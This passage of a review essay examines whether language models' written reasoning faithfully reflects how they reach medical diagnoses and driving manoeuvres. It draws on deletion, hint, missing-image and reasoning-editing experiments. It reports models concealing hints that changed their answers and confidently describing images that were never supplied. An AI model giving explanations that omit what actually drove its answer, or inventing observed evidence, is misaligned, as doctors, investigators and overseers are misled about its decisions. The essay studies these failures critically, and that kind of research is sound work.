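| Autonomous systems | 17 of 27 (63%) | 14 of 37 (38%) |

The papers behind the 63% and 38% figures come from the same months, so the drop does not mean that engineers became more careful. In July 2025, Barez and colleagues counted papers on autonomous vehicles, while the later category covers autonomous robots in general. The question changed too. The original prompt first told GPT-4o that chain of thought is not interpretable, then asked whether the paper claimed otherwise. A paper counted if it described its system as interpretable, even if none of its results depended on this.

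The overall figure also depends on which uses of the reasoning are counted. Another 15.2% of the papers in the newer count present the reasoning to people as an explanation without relying on it further. Including them would raise the total to about 37%. Counting only papers that rely on the reasoning for safety or deployment would lower it to about 3%.

GPT-4o's sorting was imperfect. A person classified 100 of the papers without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and the two sets of labels were within one level of each other for 80 papers. GPT-4o put ten papers in the top two levels that the human reader placed lower, and the reader thought nine of these made no interpretability claim at all. If the sample was typical, GPT-4o would have placed around 22 of the 100 in those levels, and the reader rejected nearly half of them. The true share could therefore be well below 21.7%, depending on how many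 papers GPT-4o missed. Barez and colleagues ran extra checks on the papers in medicine and the other high-stakes fields, however.

In a second search, 165 of 276 papers whose main goal was interpretability did not use chain of thought, and only 20 treated it as the means of interpreting the model. People who specialise in explaining models apparently rely on it much less than people who build systems with it. The counts suggest that many researchers in medicine and robotics treat chain of thought as evidence of how a model works, but they don't measure how often hospitals or carmakers do so.

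### Models that need no explanation

This argument predates chain of thought. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Rudin (2018) objected to building a complicated model and then a second, simpler one to explain it. She argued that if the explanation matched the original model perfectly, nobody would need the original. An explanation that matches 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user doesn't know when.

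An explanation that closely matches a system's predictions can still mislead. American courts use a commercial program called COMPAS to predict whether defendants will be arrested again. ProPublica built a simpler model of its predictions in which race played a part, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks this doesn't follow, since COMPAS may instead use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. In the terms used for visible reasoning, ProPublica's explanation agreed with COMPAS's predictions but may not have been faithful to how COMPAS made them.

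She proposes using models that people can fully understand instead. COMPAS takes more than 130 factors, but she reports that three rules based on age and past crimes predict rearrest equally well. She calls it a myth that accuracy always requires complexity, at least for data with meaningful categories such as age or blood pressure. Simple models also make mistakes easier to find, which matters because if clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all COMPAS forms will contain an error.

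Some medical decisions can already be made with an interpretable model. For example, the apixaban label says to halve the dose when a patient meets at least two of three conditions. A hospital can program this rule directly and show the doctor which conditions the patient meets. That display is faithful because it shows the calculation itself. Asking a language model to apply the rule adds a possible source of error and an explanation that someone has to check.

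Rudin's remedy, using models built to be easier to inspect, is much harder to apply to a driving model that works from camera images or a model that reads forty pages of hospital notes. Rudin, writing before the current language models, said she had never met a high-stakes problem that required a black box. Barez and colleagues favour her approach as a goal, but report that such models lose performance and that making them far larger to compensate is currently impractical.

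Her criticism of explanations also applies less directly to a chain of thought. She was writing about a second model that imitates the first from outside, whereas a chain of thought comes from the model that gives the answer and may help produce it. Her criticism applies more directly to the summaries that Anthropic's customers see, since a different model writes them. A doctor reading a summary depends both on the raw reasoning being faithful and on the summary keeping the parts that matter.

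*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) makes a related case about health care. It reviews the techniques of the time and describes how their failures could cause problems for decisions about individual patients. One common technique was the heat map, which highlights the parts of an image that affected the result. Rudin gives an example in which a picture of a dog has nearly identical heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". The maps show which parts of the image the model used, but not how it used them.

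Written reasoning seems to fill that gap, since a model can write that a nodule has a ragged edge and that ragged edges suggest cancer. This detail may also make readers more confident than they should be. Boris Babic and colleagues, quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*, use the term "ersatz understanding" for the false impression that an after-the-fact rationale has made a black box clearer. Ghassemi has a similar worry, and her research suggests that people find explained systems more trustworthy even when they are less accurate, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*.

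### Judging a system by its results

Ghassemi and colleagues conclude that hospitals should test models rigorously, on their own data and on data from elsewhere, and warn against making explainability a condition of use. Some philosophers of medicine go further and question why anyone expected explanations.

Some philosophers point out that doctors often use treatments nobody can explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before researchers understood how it worked. Lithium has steadied patients' moods for half a century, and its mechanism was still uncertain when these philosophers wrote. Trials had shown that the drugs helped, which mattered more to patients than knowing how they worked. An experienced doctor's judgement can be just as hard to explain. When she decides that a frail patient with three other illnesses would do badly on a standard treatment, she may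 be drawing on hundreds of cases she couldn't list.

Convincing explanations have also led to harm. For decades surgeons removed far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer because they believed that taking out as much as possible would stop the disease from returning. Clinical trials eventually disproved this. A large trial of vitamin supplements, which had seemed a reasonable way to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, found more cancer and more deaths among those who took them. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although each begins with a plausible account of why it should work. A well-written chain of thought gives a doctor the same kind of account, so a hospital has reason to put more weight on how patients fare when the model is used than on the model's reasoning.

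On this view, regulators should approve a model for a specific task, much as they approve a drug for a specific disease, after comparing it with existing care in trials that measure patients' health. Choosing a more explainable model that saves fewer lives would mean more deaths. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), whose many authors include Ghassemi, takes a similar position. It calls for experts to certify systems by checking their predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. It also distinguishes trust, a feeling of confidence, from reliance, which can be based on consistent performance even when the user doesn't understand the system.

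Other philosophers reply that accuracy helps a patient only through what doctors do with the result. A slightly less accurate model that doctors understand and use properly could lead to better health than a more accurate one that they ignore or misread.

In self-driving, the corresponding argument relies on crash statistics. In 2024 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, worked with the insurer Swiss Re to compare claims from 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers. They reported 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury. Swiss Re had its own data on human drivers, but Waymo's staff helped write the study, so it wasn't fully independent. Still, insurance claims are hard to dispute, and they can be counted without reading the car's reasoning.

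### What averages leave out

Good results can hide a dangerous rule, as a well-known case in medicine shows. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than the alternatives. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This was true in the data because doctors usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. A hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to send home would have put those patients in danger.

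Defenders of outcome testing blame the choice of task. The model correctly predicted who would die under normal care, but nobody had validated it for deciding who needed that care. This is a fair point, but the model would have looked excellent when tested on past records, and a trial might have revealed the problem only after some patients had died. Someone who could see the rule about asthma would have questioned it beforehand. Visible reasoning would help in such a case only if the rule appeared in it, and experiments are needed to find out whether such rules appear in the visible reasoning of medical models.

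Averages can also hide high error rates in small groups. A model that is right for 98% of patients could be wrong half the time for a group that makes up 2% of them. Trials can miss rare errors entirely. If a model seriously harms one patient in 5,000, there is about a two-thirds chance that a trial with 2,000 patients will include no such case.

The same difficulty affects driving, because deaths are rare even with human drivers. American drivers are involved in about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, or one every 83 million miles. If a driverless fleet had the same rate, its chance of driving *n* miles without a death would be e^(−*n*/83 million), which falls to 5% at about 250 million miles. A company would therefore need roughly 250 million miles without a death to show, with the usual 95% confidence, that its cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. That is about ten times the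 distance in the Swiss Re comparison. Minor crashes are common enough to compare much sooner, but a fleet could have fewer of them and still fail badly in an unusual situation, such as a person lying in the road.

Even a complete performance record applies only to the software that produced it. Waymo has changed its software and expanded to new cities since 2024, and a hospital's provider may retire the model that the hospital tested. Restarting the count after every update would leave most systems permanently unproven. Carrying the old figures over assumes that the update changed nothing important, and an engineer can't defend that assumption without knowing something about how the system makes decisions. An investigator of a single crash needs the same knowledge, because a low crash rate across the fleet can't explain why one car failed to stop.

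## Whether the stated reasons produce the answer in medicine

Suppose a model names the right disease and cites three findings from the patient's notes. A hospital that wants to rely on the explanation needs to know whether those findings produced the diagnosis or the model would have named the same disease without them. Researchers have tested this by deleting the cited findings from exam questions, and have run related tests with missing or mismatched medical images. The models mostly kept their answers when a cited finding was deleted, but nobody has ruled out an innocent explanation. The image tests give stronger reason to doubt that the stated reasons produce the answers.

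### Deleting the evidence that a model cites

Afolabi and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 on 100 licensing-exam questions from the MedQA collection. Each model had to choose an answer, list up to five reasoning steps and support each step with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then replaced one quotation in the question with REDACTED and asked again. They called a step causal if redacting its quotation changed the answer.

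In one example, a six-month-old boy has repeated bacterial infections, light skin and silver hair, and his white blood cells contain large bubbles full of microbes. The correct diagnosis is Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited disorder of the immune system. The model quoted the parts of the question describing the infections, the colouring and the cells, so the researchers made three altered versions of the question, each with one quotation removed.

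They summarised the results as causal density, which is the average share of a model's cited steps whose removal changes its answer:

Causal density = (1/*N*) × Σ (*c*ᵢ / *T*ᵢ)

Here *N* is the number of questions, *T*ᵢ is the number of steps the model cited for question *i*, and *c*ᵢ is the number of those steps whose removal changed the answer. If a model cites five steps and only one of them changes the answer when removed, that question contributes 0.2 to the average. Causal density was 0.10 for ChatGPT, 0.11 for Gemini and 0.12 for Claude. About nine times in ten, removing the words a model had quoted for a step did not change its answer.

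Afolabi and colleagues also report that removing steps helped the models more often than it harmed them, which they see as a sign of unfaithfulness. But this compares rates from groups of very different sizes. On the 8 questions ChatGPT first got wrong, 31% of removals corrected its answer. On the 92 it first got right, 5% of removals made its answer wrong. Over all the questions, the removals did more harm than good, and ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 92% to 90%. Gemini's accuracy fell by 5 points. Claude's fell by 1 point according to the main text but by 8 according to a table in the appendix, and the larger drop fits the other results better.

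*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) ran a similar test on six models with 150 MedQA questions. Each model answered each question and listed the clinical concepts it rated most important, such as "cardiac anomalies". The researchers then removed the explicit mentions of one concept from the question and asked again. On average, 23.3% of the cited concepts were necessary, meaning that removing the concept changed the answer.

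The concepts mattered less when the model was right. Removing one changed 21.2% of correct answers and 39.8% of wrong ones. Bolla and colleagues call this a "correctness paradox" and suggest that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts, then justify those answers in plausible clinical language. If so, a good exam score would be weak evidence that a model's explanations show how it reached its answers.

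Both studies scored a list of reasons that the model wrote as part of its reply, not its raw chain of thought.

### Three findings that each suffice

The researchers deleted evidence from the question and had the model write new reasoning about what remained, rather than editing the reasoning itself. They measured whether the answer depended on a particular piece of evidence, but a model can use evidence even when it would have given the same answer without it.

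Suppose an exam question asks why a woman has an overactive thyroid. She has bulging eyes, thickened skin on her shins, and antibodies that stimulate the thyroid. Each finding points to Graves' disease and to none of the other options. Imagine a model that openly gives Graves' disease 3 points for each finding and chooses it if the total is at least 3. The total is 9, and the model's explanation accurately lists all three findings as reasons for its choice.

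If a researcher deletes the bulging eyes, the total falls to 6 and the answer stays the same. Deleting the skin or the antibodies instead has the same effect. The causal density is therefore 0 out of 3, even though every finding contributed equally and the explanation was perfectly faithful. If the findings were vaguer and worth 1 point each, the total would be exactly 3. Deleting any one of them would lower it to 2 and change the answer, so the causal density would be 3 out of 3. The model works the same way and its explanation is equally faithful in both cases, so the scores differ only because the first case has spare evidence.

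The case of the boy with silver hair shows this problem in practice. When the researchers removed the words "recurrent bacterial infections", the next sentence still said that he had been in hospital several times because of bacterial infections. Even if they had removed both mentions, his hair or his blood cells would probably have been enough to pick out Chediak-Higashi syndrome from the five options. Exam writers often include several clues to the same diagnosis, so we should expect low scores even from a model that uses all of them.

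Spare evidence could also explain why deletions changed correct answers less often than wrong ones. A model usually gets a question right when the evidence strongly favours one option, so its answer can stay the same after one finding is removed. When it gets a question wrong, two options are often close, and removing one finding can change the answer. Afolabi and colleagues found the same gap. Removing a quotation changed 5%, 11% and 9% of correct answers for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, but it turned at least 31%, 14% and 22% of wrong answers into right ones, not counting changes from one wrong answer to another.

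Bolla and colleagues also found that necessity rose with difficulty. For MiniMax-M2.5, one of the models, removing a concept changed the answer 3.5% of the time on easy questions and 38.2% on hard ones. The points example predicts this, since hard questions have less evidence to spare. The researchers suggest that models used shortcuts on easy questions and had to reason through hard ones, which would also explain the result. They had only 23 hard questions. They also defined difficulty by how often the six models failed, so this result partly repeats the gap between right and wrong answers.

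Researchers know about this ambiguity. Afolabi and colleagues describe their figures as a lower bound on causal influence, because removing one step at a time can't detect steps that work together. In *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) also criticize the method because it can't distinguish an unnecessary step from one that repeats information still in the question. Bolla and colleagues concede that a deletion may leave redundant clues in place.

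### Answers that change by chance

Deletion scores can also be too high, because a model may change its answer for reasons unrelated to the deletion. Bolla and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini reword each question in three ways without altering the clinical details, then counted how often the answer changed. They treated this as a separate measure of stability, but it also gives a baseline for the deletion scores.

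| Model | Answer changed after deleting a cited concept | Answer changed after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B distilled version) | 33% | 14% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 28% | 30% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 28% | 51% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 16% |
| MedGemma-27B | 23% | 10% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13% | 14% |

For three of the six models, rewording the question changed the answer at least as often as deleting a concept the model had labeled important. Their deletion scores may therefore contain no information about which concepts the models used. The results for DeepSeek-R1 and MedGemma are more encouraging, since deletions changed their answers more than twice as often as rewording did. The comparison is rough because rewriting a whole question alters more words than deleting one concept. Manalu and colleagues subtracted the effect of a paraphrase in their driving experiments to deal with this problem,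 and Bolla and colleagues could have done something similar.

Bolla and colleagues' worked example shows why the baseline matters. GPT-4o-mini chose low parathyroid hormone as the likely finding in a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. The five concepts it cited included DiGeorge syndrome, which was its diagnosis, and an underactive parathyroid gland, which is a consequence of that syndrome. The printed summary of the case mentions neither, except that low parathyroid hormone is one of the answer options. Bolla and colleagues count both concepts as causal because the answer changed when they "removed" them, but it is hard to see what they could have removed apart from the answer itself. One of the three rewordings also changed the model's answer to this question, so chance may partly explain the change.

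Chance may also explain the gap between right and wrong answers. The researchers asked each question ten times and found that the less consistently a model answered, the more often a deletion changed its answer. Bolla and colleagues conclude that a model that always gives the same answer may have a stable shortcut. But if a model's answers already vary between two options, its answer will sometimes change after a deletion even when the deleted concept had no effect. Models' answers vary most on the questions they get wrong.

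Comparisons between models call for similar caution. Pairs of models chose the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited. Overlap is the number of concepts both models cited divided by the number of different concepts cited by either, so two models that each cite five and share one would score 11%. Bolla and colleagues warn that two models can agree without corroborating each other's reasoning, which is good advice for a doctor who asks a second model to check the first. However, when one model answered the same question repeatedly, its own lists of concepts overlapped by only 3% to 14%. The lists seem to be a fairly arbitrary selection from many relevant facts, so the low overlap between models doesn't show that they reasoned differently.

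### Evidence that models use shortcuts

Spare evidence, chance or shortcuts could explain these scores, and there is separate evidence that medical models take shortcuts. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. A model that works out the diagnosis from the findings and then looks for it among the options should find that it isn't there.

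All six models did worse on the altered questions. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 85% to 49% and Llama-3.3-70B's from 81% to 43%. The two models built for reasoning lost the least, with DeepSeek-R1 falling from 93% to 84% and o3-mini from 96% to 79%. The models apparently got some of the original questions right by recognising a familiar answer.

The test doesn't examine what the models wrote, so it can't show that any explanation was unfaithful. A sound reasoner might also hesitate to choose "none", especially when a question asks for the best next step and another option is acceptable. Bedi and colleagues didn't give the altered test to doctors, whose scores would have shown how much of the drop comes from the awkward format. The models are also old now. Still, the result makes it harder to assume that the low deletion scores come only from spare evidence. If a model recognises the answer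 from the list of options, deleting the findings it cites won't change much.

### Hints that change the answer

Hint tests avoid the problem of spare evidence because researchers add a hint to the question instead of removing information. When Afolabi and colleagues added a hint that named a wrong option, ChatGPT chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Their accuracy fell from around 90% to 26%, 20% and 13%, respectively.

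Claude mentioned the hint in 51 of its 100 explanations, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did. Claude chose the suggested option about 80% of the time whether or not it mentioned the hint. When the hint was correct, none of the models' explanations mentioned it. The models would have answered most of those questions correctly anyway, but the hint changed between 9 and 14 out of 100 answers for each model. A doctor who suggests the right drug could therefore receive what looks like independent confirmation.

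A search for phrases such as "the hint suggests" may have missed subtler references. A line that states the correct answer is more forceful than a doctor's passing thought, and a model might reasonably treat it as an instruction. Researchers disagree about how much such tests show in general. At the least, these explanations often omitted something that had changed the answer, and a doctor reading them couldn't have told which explanations were incomplete.

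Another irrelevant cue, the position of the correct answer in earlier questions, had little effect on the models. Afolabi and colleagues gave them three sample questions whose correct answer was always option B, then a question whose correct answer was a different option. The models wrongly chose B only 1% or 2% of the time. A similar trick worked much better on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 in 2023, so newer models may have improved, or these questions may have been too easy to reveal the weakness. No explanation mentioned the position of the answers, but position had so little effect that there was little to disclose.

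*MedOmni-45°* (Ji, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a larger hint test, found that whether the reasoning acknowledges a hint depends heavily on the model and the hint. The test combined 1,304 questions based on Chinese medical textbooks and licensing exams with 500 from a public collection. Each question was given seven kinds of hint, including a user's suggestion, a reference to clinical guidelines and a claim about the model's own earlier answer. Another language model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint, and people checked some of its judgements.

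QwQ-32B, a downloadable model that shows its raw reasoning, had a disclosure score of up to 84%, while GPT-4o scored between 20% and 30%. The researchers couldn't score o4-mini-high, another OpenAI model, because it often gave no reasoning. The gap between QwQ-32B and GPT-4o is consistent with the argument from Korbak and colleagues that raw reasoning is under less pressure to look good than a reply, but the two models differ in many other ways that could also explain it.

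It is also unclear what these scores measure. Ji and colleagues' printed formula divides the number of switches to the hinted answer that the model disclosed by the number of all questions, including those where the hint had no effect. By that formula, QwQ-32B could score 84% only if it switched on at least 84% of questions, yet they report that it resisted hints better than average. They probably divided by the number of switches instead. The choice of divisor affects how to read their lowest scores. Average disclosure fell below 10% when the hint referred to the model's earlier answer, but that hint rarely changed the final choice, so the printed formula would give a low score even if the model disclosed every switch.

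### What doctors and patients made of the answers

Afolabi and colleagues also asked five physicians and ten laypeople to rate the three models' replies to 30 medical questions from the Reddit forum r/AskDocs. The raters didn't know which model wrote each reply. On a scale from 1 to 5, the physicians gave ChatGPT 4.03 for medical accuracy, Claude 3.65 and Gemini 3.49. Their ratings differed more for completeness, where ChatGPT scored 4.19 and Gemini 2.98. The laypeople rated the models almost equally trustworthy, at 3.98, 3.91 and 3.83.

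Laypeople found ChatGPT's replies harder to understand when physicians rated them more accurate. They trusted Gemini's replies more when physicians rated them more accurate, but there was no such link for ChatGPT or Claude. With so few raters and questions, these correlations could easily change in a larger study, but they suggest that a patient's trust is a poor guide to whether a reply is correct.

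The ratings can't show whether the models' explanations were faithful, and the prompt asked only for a short answer without unnecessary details. In *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Model*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) set out detailed standards for grading longer written reasoning, but they warn that even a high grade isn't evidence of how the model reached its answer.

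### Findings from images that aren't there

Researchers can remove all the visual evidence at once by withholding a medical image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about images without attaching any. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the other models they tested described details of the missing images more than 60% of the time on average, without expressing doubt. With extra instructions of the kind researchers commonly use in evaluations, most models did so at least 90% of the time.

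Asadi and colleagues then asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose missing images of five kinds, including chest X-rays, brain scans and photographs of skin, 200 times each. It often reported a normal result or gave no diagnosis, but overall it more often named a disease, including heart attacks and melanoma. If a patient's skin photograph failed to upload, the model could therefore still describe a dangerous mole. Its written reasoning about missing images looked the same as its reasoning about real ones.

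The models also answered many questions correctly without the images. Across six benchmarks, four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy, and the medical benchmarks were among the most affected. These figures overstate the problem, because guessing alone gets some questions right. On a yes-or-no test, a model that scores 80% with images would keep 62.5% of that accuracy by tossing a coin. The researchers also trained a small language model, which couldn't process images, on the text of chest X-ray questions. On new questions from the same collection, it outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average and wrote convincing explanations of what the X-rays showed.

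A sentence about a shadow in the left lung is therefore weak evidence that the model saw one. Models may still use the images they are given. Software can easily check that a file has arrived, but it is harder to tell whether a model used the image or described what such images usually show. *Mirage* suggests comparing a model's answers with and without the image, since answers that hardly change can't depend much on it. *Mirage Probes* (2026) uses the same comparison to label suspicious answers, then tests whether they can be detected from the model's internal states, because the text alone doesn't reveal them.

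A scan from the wrong patient is harder for a model to reject than a blank image. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes tests with blank images and with real images of the right kind that didn't belong to the question. Before special training, the models gave ungrounded answers to between 45% and 88% of these inputs. Training reduced this to between 3% and 18%. The trained models no longer made up findings for blank images, and most of the remaining failures involved a plausible image from the wrong case. They also refused to answer some questions about valid images, which a hospital using them would have to accept.

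### Changing the reasoning itself

In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal and Mahanta (2026) changed the written reasoning without changing the evidence, which none of the experiments above did. They tested two downloadable medical models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma. Each model was given a radiology image and wrote its reasoning and answer. Another language model then changed one clinical detail in the reasoning, such as the side of the body or whether a mass was present, and identified the answer the edited text implied. The researchers made the medical model continue from the edited text as though the model had written that text itself.

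When the edited reasoning called for a different answer, LLaVA-Med gave that answer 73.5% of the time and MedGemma 61.6%. Both figures are far higher than the deletion scores, including the 23% that Bolla and colleagues found for MedGemma. The studies used different questions, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they show that results depend heavily on whether researchers remove evidence from the question or change the reasoning.

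The figures fell to 33.3% for LLaVA-Med and 55.9% for MedGemma when Bhowal and Mahanta instead put the edited text in the prompt as evidence. In that version, rewording the text without changing its meaning altered only 1.7% and 2.8% of answers, so random changes explain little of the effect. Both models responded least to edits that swapped left and right, so a radiologist should take particular care to check that the side in the explanation matches the side in the answer.

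The experiment shows that these models use what they have written, but many of the questions had yes-or-no answers. If the question is whether there is a mass, reasoning edited to rule one out almost gives the answer. In normal use, the image may determine both the reasoning and the answer, with the text having little effect of its own. The text can also influence the answer while being wrong about the image. A model could describe a nodule that isn't in the scan and then base its diagnosis on it. A doctor reading that explanation would learn what led to the diagnosis, but she would still have to look at the scan to find out whether the nodule was there.

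### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could measure how far spare evidence lowers deletion scores by removing cited findings in groups as well as one at a time. In the thyroid question, they would remove the eye, skin and antibody findings in every combination, including any repeated mentions. They would also remove similar amounts of material that the model hadn't cited, and reword the question without removing anything. They would run each version several times to measure random changes.

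Suppose one model really uses all three findings, while another recognises Graves' disease from an uncited detail, perhaps the wording of the options, and cites the findings for show. The two should behave differently:

| Change to the question | Model that uses the three findings | Model that uses an uncited detail |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one cited finding | Same answer, but less strongly favoured | No change |
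| Remove all three | Different answer | Same answer |
| Remove the uncited detail | Same answer | Different answer |

A third model might use only the antibodies and turn to the other findings when the antibodies are missing. Like the model that uses all three findings, it would keep its answer after any single deletion and change it only when all three were gone. To tell these two models apart, researchers need to record the probability the model gives to each option as well as its final choice. Deleting only the bulging eyes should somewhat lower the probability the model gives to Graves' disease if it uses all three findings, but should have no effect if it uses the eyes only when the antibodies are missing.

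Last, researchers would leave the question intact and change the three findings in the reasoning, one at a time and together, as Bhowal and Mahanta did with single details. This would show whether the written reasoning has any effect on the answer beyond that of the evidence it describes. This test requires a model that researchers can run themselves, but a hospital could do the deletions on a hosted model, estimating probabilities from repeated runs if the provider doesn't supply them.

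The deletions would not require an unusually large number of runs. A question with five cited findings has 32 versions, including the original. Running every version of 150 questions ten times would take 48,000 runs per model, before adding the rewordings and the uncited material. Ji and colleagues collected about 189,000 responses for their benchmark.

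## Whether the stated reasons produce the manoeuvre in self-driving

Driving models are easier to test than medical ones. Researchers can measure a shift of a few centimetres in a car's path, while an exam answer either changes or stays the same. They can also rewrite a downloadable model's reasoning directly, whereas most of the medical studies only removed evidence from the question. Even so, they disagree about Alpamayo-1.5, an NVIDIA model that several groups have tested. In one experiment, a false sentence in its reasoning made it drive into a simulated pedestrian, but in another, contradictory sentences didn't change its path at all.

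### Rewriting the reasoning in a fixed scene

Manalu and colleagues give a driving model an edited version of its reasoning and measure how far the model's path moves. They keep the images, motion history and random seed the same.

Three of the edits change the meaning. In the first, another language model rewrites the decision, so that a nudge to the left around a truck on the right becomes a nudge to the right around a truck on the left. The second negates the decision with a fixed template, and the third substitutes a decision from a different scene. Two others remove the meaning, one by deleting the text and the other by replacing it with dots of the same length.

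The researchers measure how far the path moves with the average displacement error (ADE), which is the average distance between matching points on the two paths:

ADE = (1/*H*) × Σ ‖*w*ᵢ − *w*′ᵢ‖

Here *H* is the number of points on each path, *w*ᵢ is a point on the original path and *w*′ᵢ is the matching point on the new one. If two paths have four points each, and the matching points are 0, 0.5, 1 and 2.5 metres apart, the ADE is 1 metre. Engineers normally use ADE to compare a model's path with a human driver's, which is why it is called an error. In this case both paths come from the same model, so a high value doesn't mean the model drove badly.

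The researchers then subtract the shift that a harmless paraphrase causes. If reversing the decision moves the path by 0.9 metres and the paraphrase moves it by 0.2, the change of meaning accounts for 0.7. Finally, they blank the cameras and measure how far the path moves, so that they can compare the text's effect with the cameras' effect in each model. In Alpamayo-1.5, rewriting the decision moved the path by 0.639 metres after the subtraction, which is 19.5% of the 3.28 metres it moved when the cameras were blanked.

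The tests covered four models, using 799 scenes from the public DriveLM collection and 349 driving events recorded by NVIDIA. The middle columns of the table show how much the path moved, as a percentage of how much it moved when the cameras were blanked. A negative figure means the edit moved the path less than the paraphrase did.

| Model and scenes | Deleting the text | Changing its meaning (three edits) | Path went in the stated direction |
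|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19.0% | 0.5%, 0.7%, 8.3% | 187 of 202 |
| AutoVLA, NVIDIA | 25.9% | 1.4%, 4.3%, 10.1% | 66 of 74 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7.4% | −0.7%, 0.9%, 4.4% | Too few cases |
| Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA | 6.8% | 2.2%, 3.1%, 14.9% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, NVIDIA | 0.2% | 14.5%, 18.3%, 19.5% | 71 of 155 |

Deleting the reasoning text or replacing it with dots moved AutoVLA's and ORION's paths by 15.65% on average, compared with 3.26% for the three changes to its meaning. These averages appear to count AutoVLA twice, once for each set of scenes, which raises the first figure. Missing reasoning is probably unlike anything in the models' training data, so it may disturb the path even if they make little use of the words.

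Alpamayo-1.5 shows the opposite pattern. Reversing its text moved the path noticeably, but deleting the text moved it only 5 millimetres more than a paraphrase did. The text can change the path but doesn't seem necessary to produce it, presumably because the images and the car's recent motion already contain the same information. The 19.5% therefore shows that a false sentence can move the car off its path, but an investigator shouldn't conclude from it that the true sentence produced the original path.

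### How large an effect to expect

It is hard to say whether 19.5% is a lot, because the reported average mixes edits that call for very different changes in path. Suppose a car is travelling at 36 km/h and the edit changes "keep going" to "stop". If the car then braked at 2 metres per second squared, its path over the next 6.4 seconds (the length of an Alpamayo path) would lie on average about 13.5 metres from the original, which is four times the effect of blanking the cameras. If the edit instead changes a one-metre nudge to the left into a one-metre nudge to the right, following it fully would move the path by 2 metres at most. An average of 0.639 metres could therefore mean that the model follows most edits about steering and few about stopping, or that it follows all of them weakly.

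ADE also measures only how far the path moved, not whether it moved as the new text required. A model that speeds up when the new text is an instruction to stop gets the same score as one that brakes. ORION's path moved by 4.4% when the researchers negated its decision, but a different experiment suggests that some of that movement may have been in the wrong direction.

### Influence and agreement come apart

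AutoVLA's text usually matched its path but had little influence on it. Alpamayo-1.5 responded much more when the meaning of its text changed, but its path went in the stated direction only 46% of the time. An engineer who checked only whether the text matched the path would have trusted AutoVLA's reasons over Alpamayo-1.5's.

If the images or the driving instruction determine both AutoVLA's text and its path, the text is still useful for labelling scenes. An engineer could search thousands of hours of driving for scenes in which the model wrote that it would yield, and in most of them it would have yielded. But she shouldn't expect correcting a bad sentence to improve the path, and an investigator would learn little from the text about why the car turned.

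If the stated reasoning influences the manoeuvre, a false sentence in it can contribute to a crash, so engineers have to check for false sentences as they would for a faulty sensor. An investigator can correct the sentence, rerun the scene and see whether the car still crashes. She can't tell this from reading the reasoning alone, and if the reasoning doesn't match the manoeuvre, she can't even tell from it what the car was about to do.

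Agreement between the stated reasoning and the car's path has some value for safety, whatever causes it. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, collected 150 pairs of reasoning text and path from Alpamayo-1.5 in simulations that NVIDIA had reconstructed from real drives. People judged 100 of the texts reliable, meaning that they were true to the scene, proposed a safe manoeuvre and made sense. The path carried out the stated manoeuvre in 74 of these cases. Two of those 74 paths were unsafe, compared with 7 of the 26 that departed from the text. The numbers are small, and a second person checked only 10 of the 150 pairs, but a mismatch seems a reasonable cue for closer inspection. Yu and colleagues built programs that search for mismatches while the car is driving.

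The other 50 texts are a more basic problem. In 43 of them, the model cited something the images didn't support, such as a vehicle "ahead in our lane" that was in the next one. Texts about lane changes were reliable in only 16 of 42 cases. The researchers chose scenes for variety, so the one-third error rate isn't an estimate for ordinary driving.

### Bends in the road

The 46% for Alpamayo-1.5 is about what guessing would achieve, but this low figure may be largely due to how Manalu and colleagues classified each path's direction. They checked whether the path's last point lay to the left or right of the car's starting direction, without considering the shape of the road.

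Yu and colleagues give an example in which judging a path by its last point gives the wrong answer. The model wrote that it would nudge left because a rubbish bin was sticking out into its lane. The car did move 1.5 metres left within the lane, from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it. But because the road curved to the right, the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the starting direction, so its last point appears to contradict the text.

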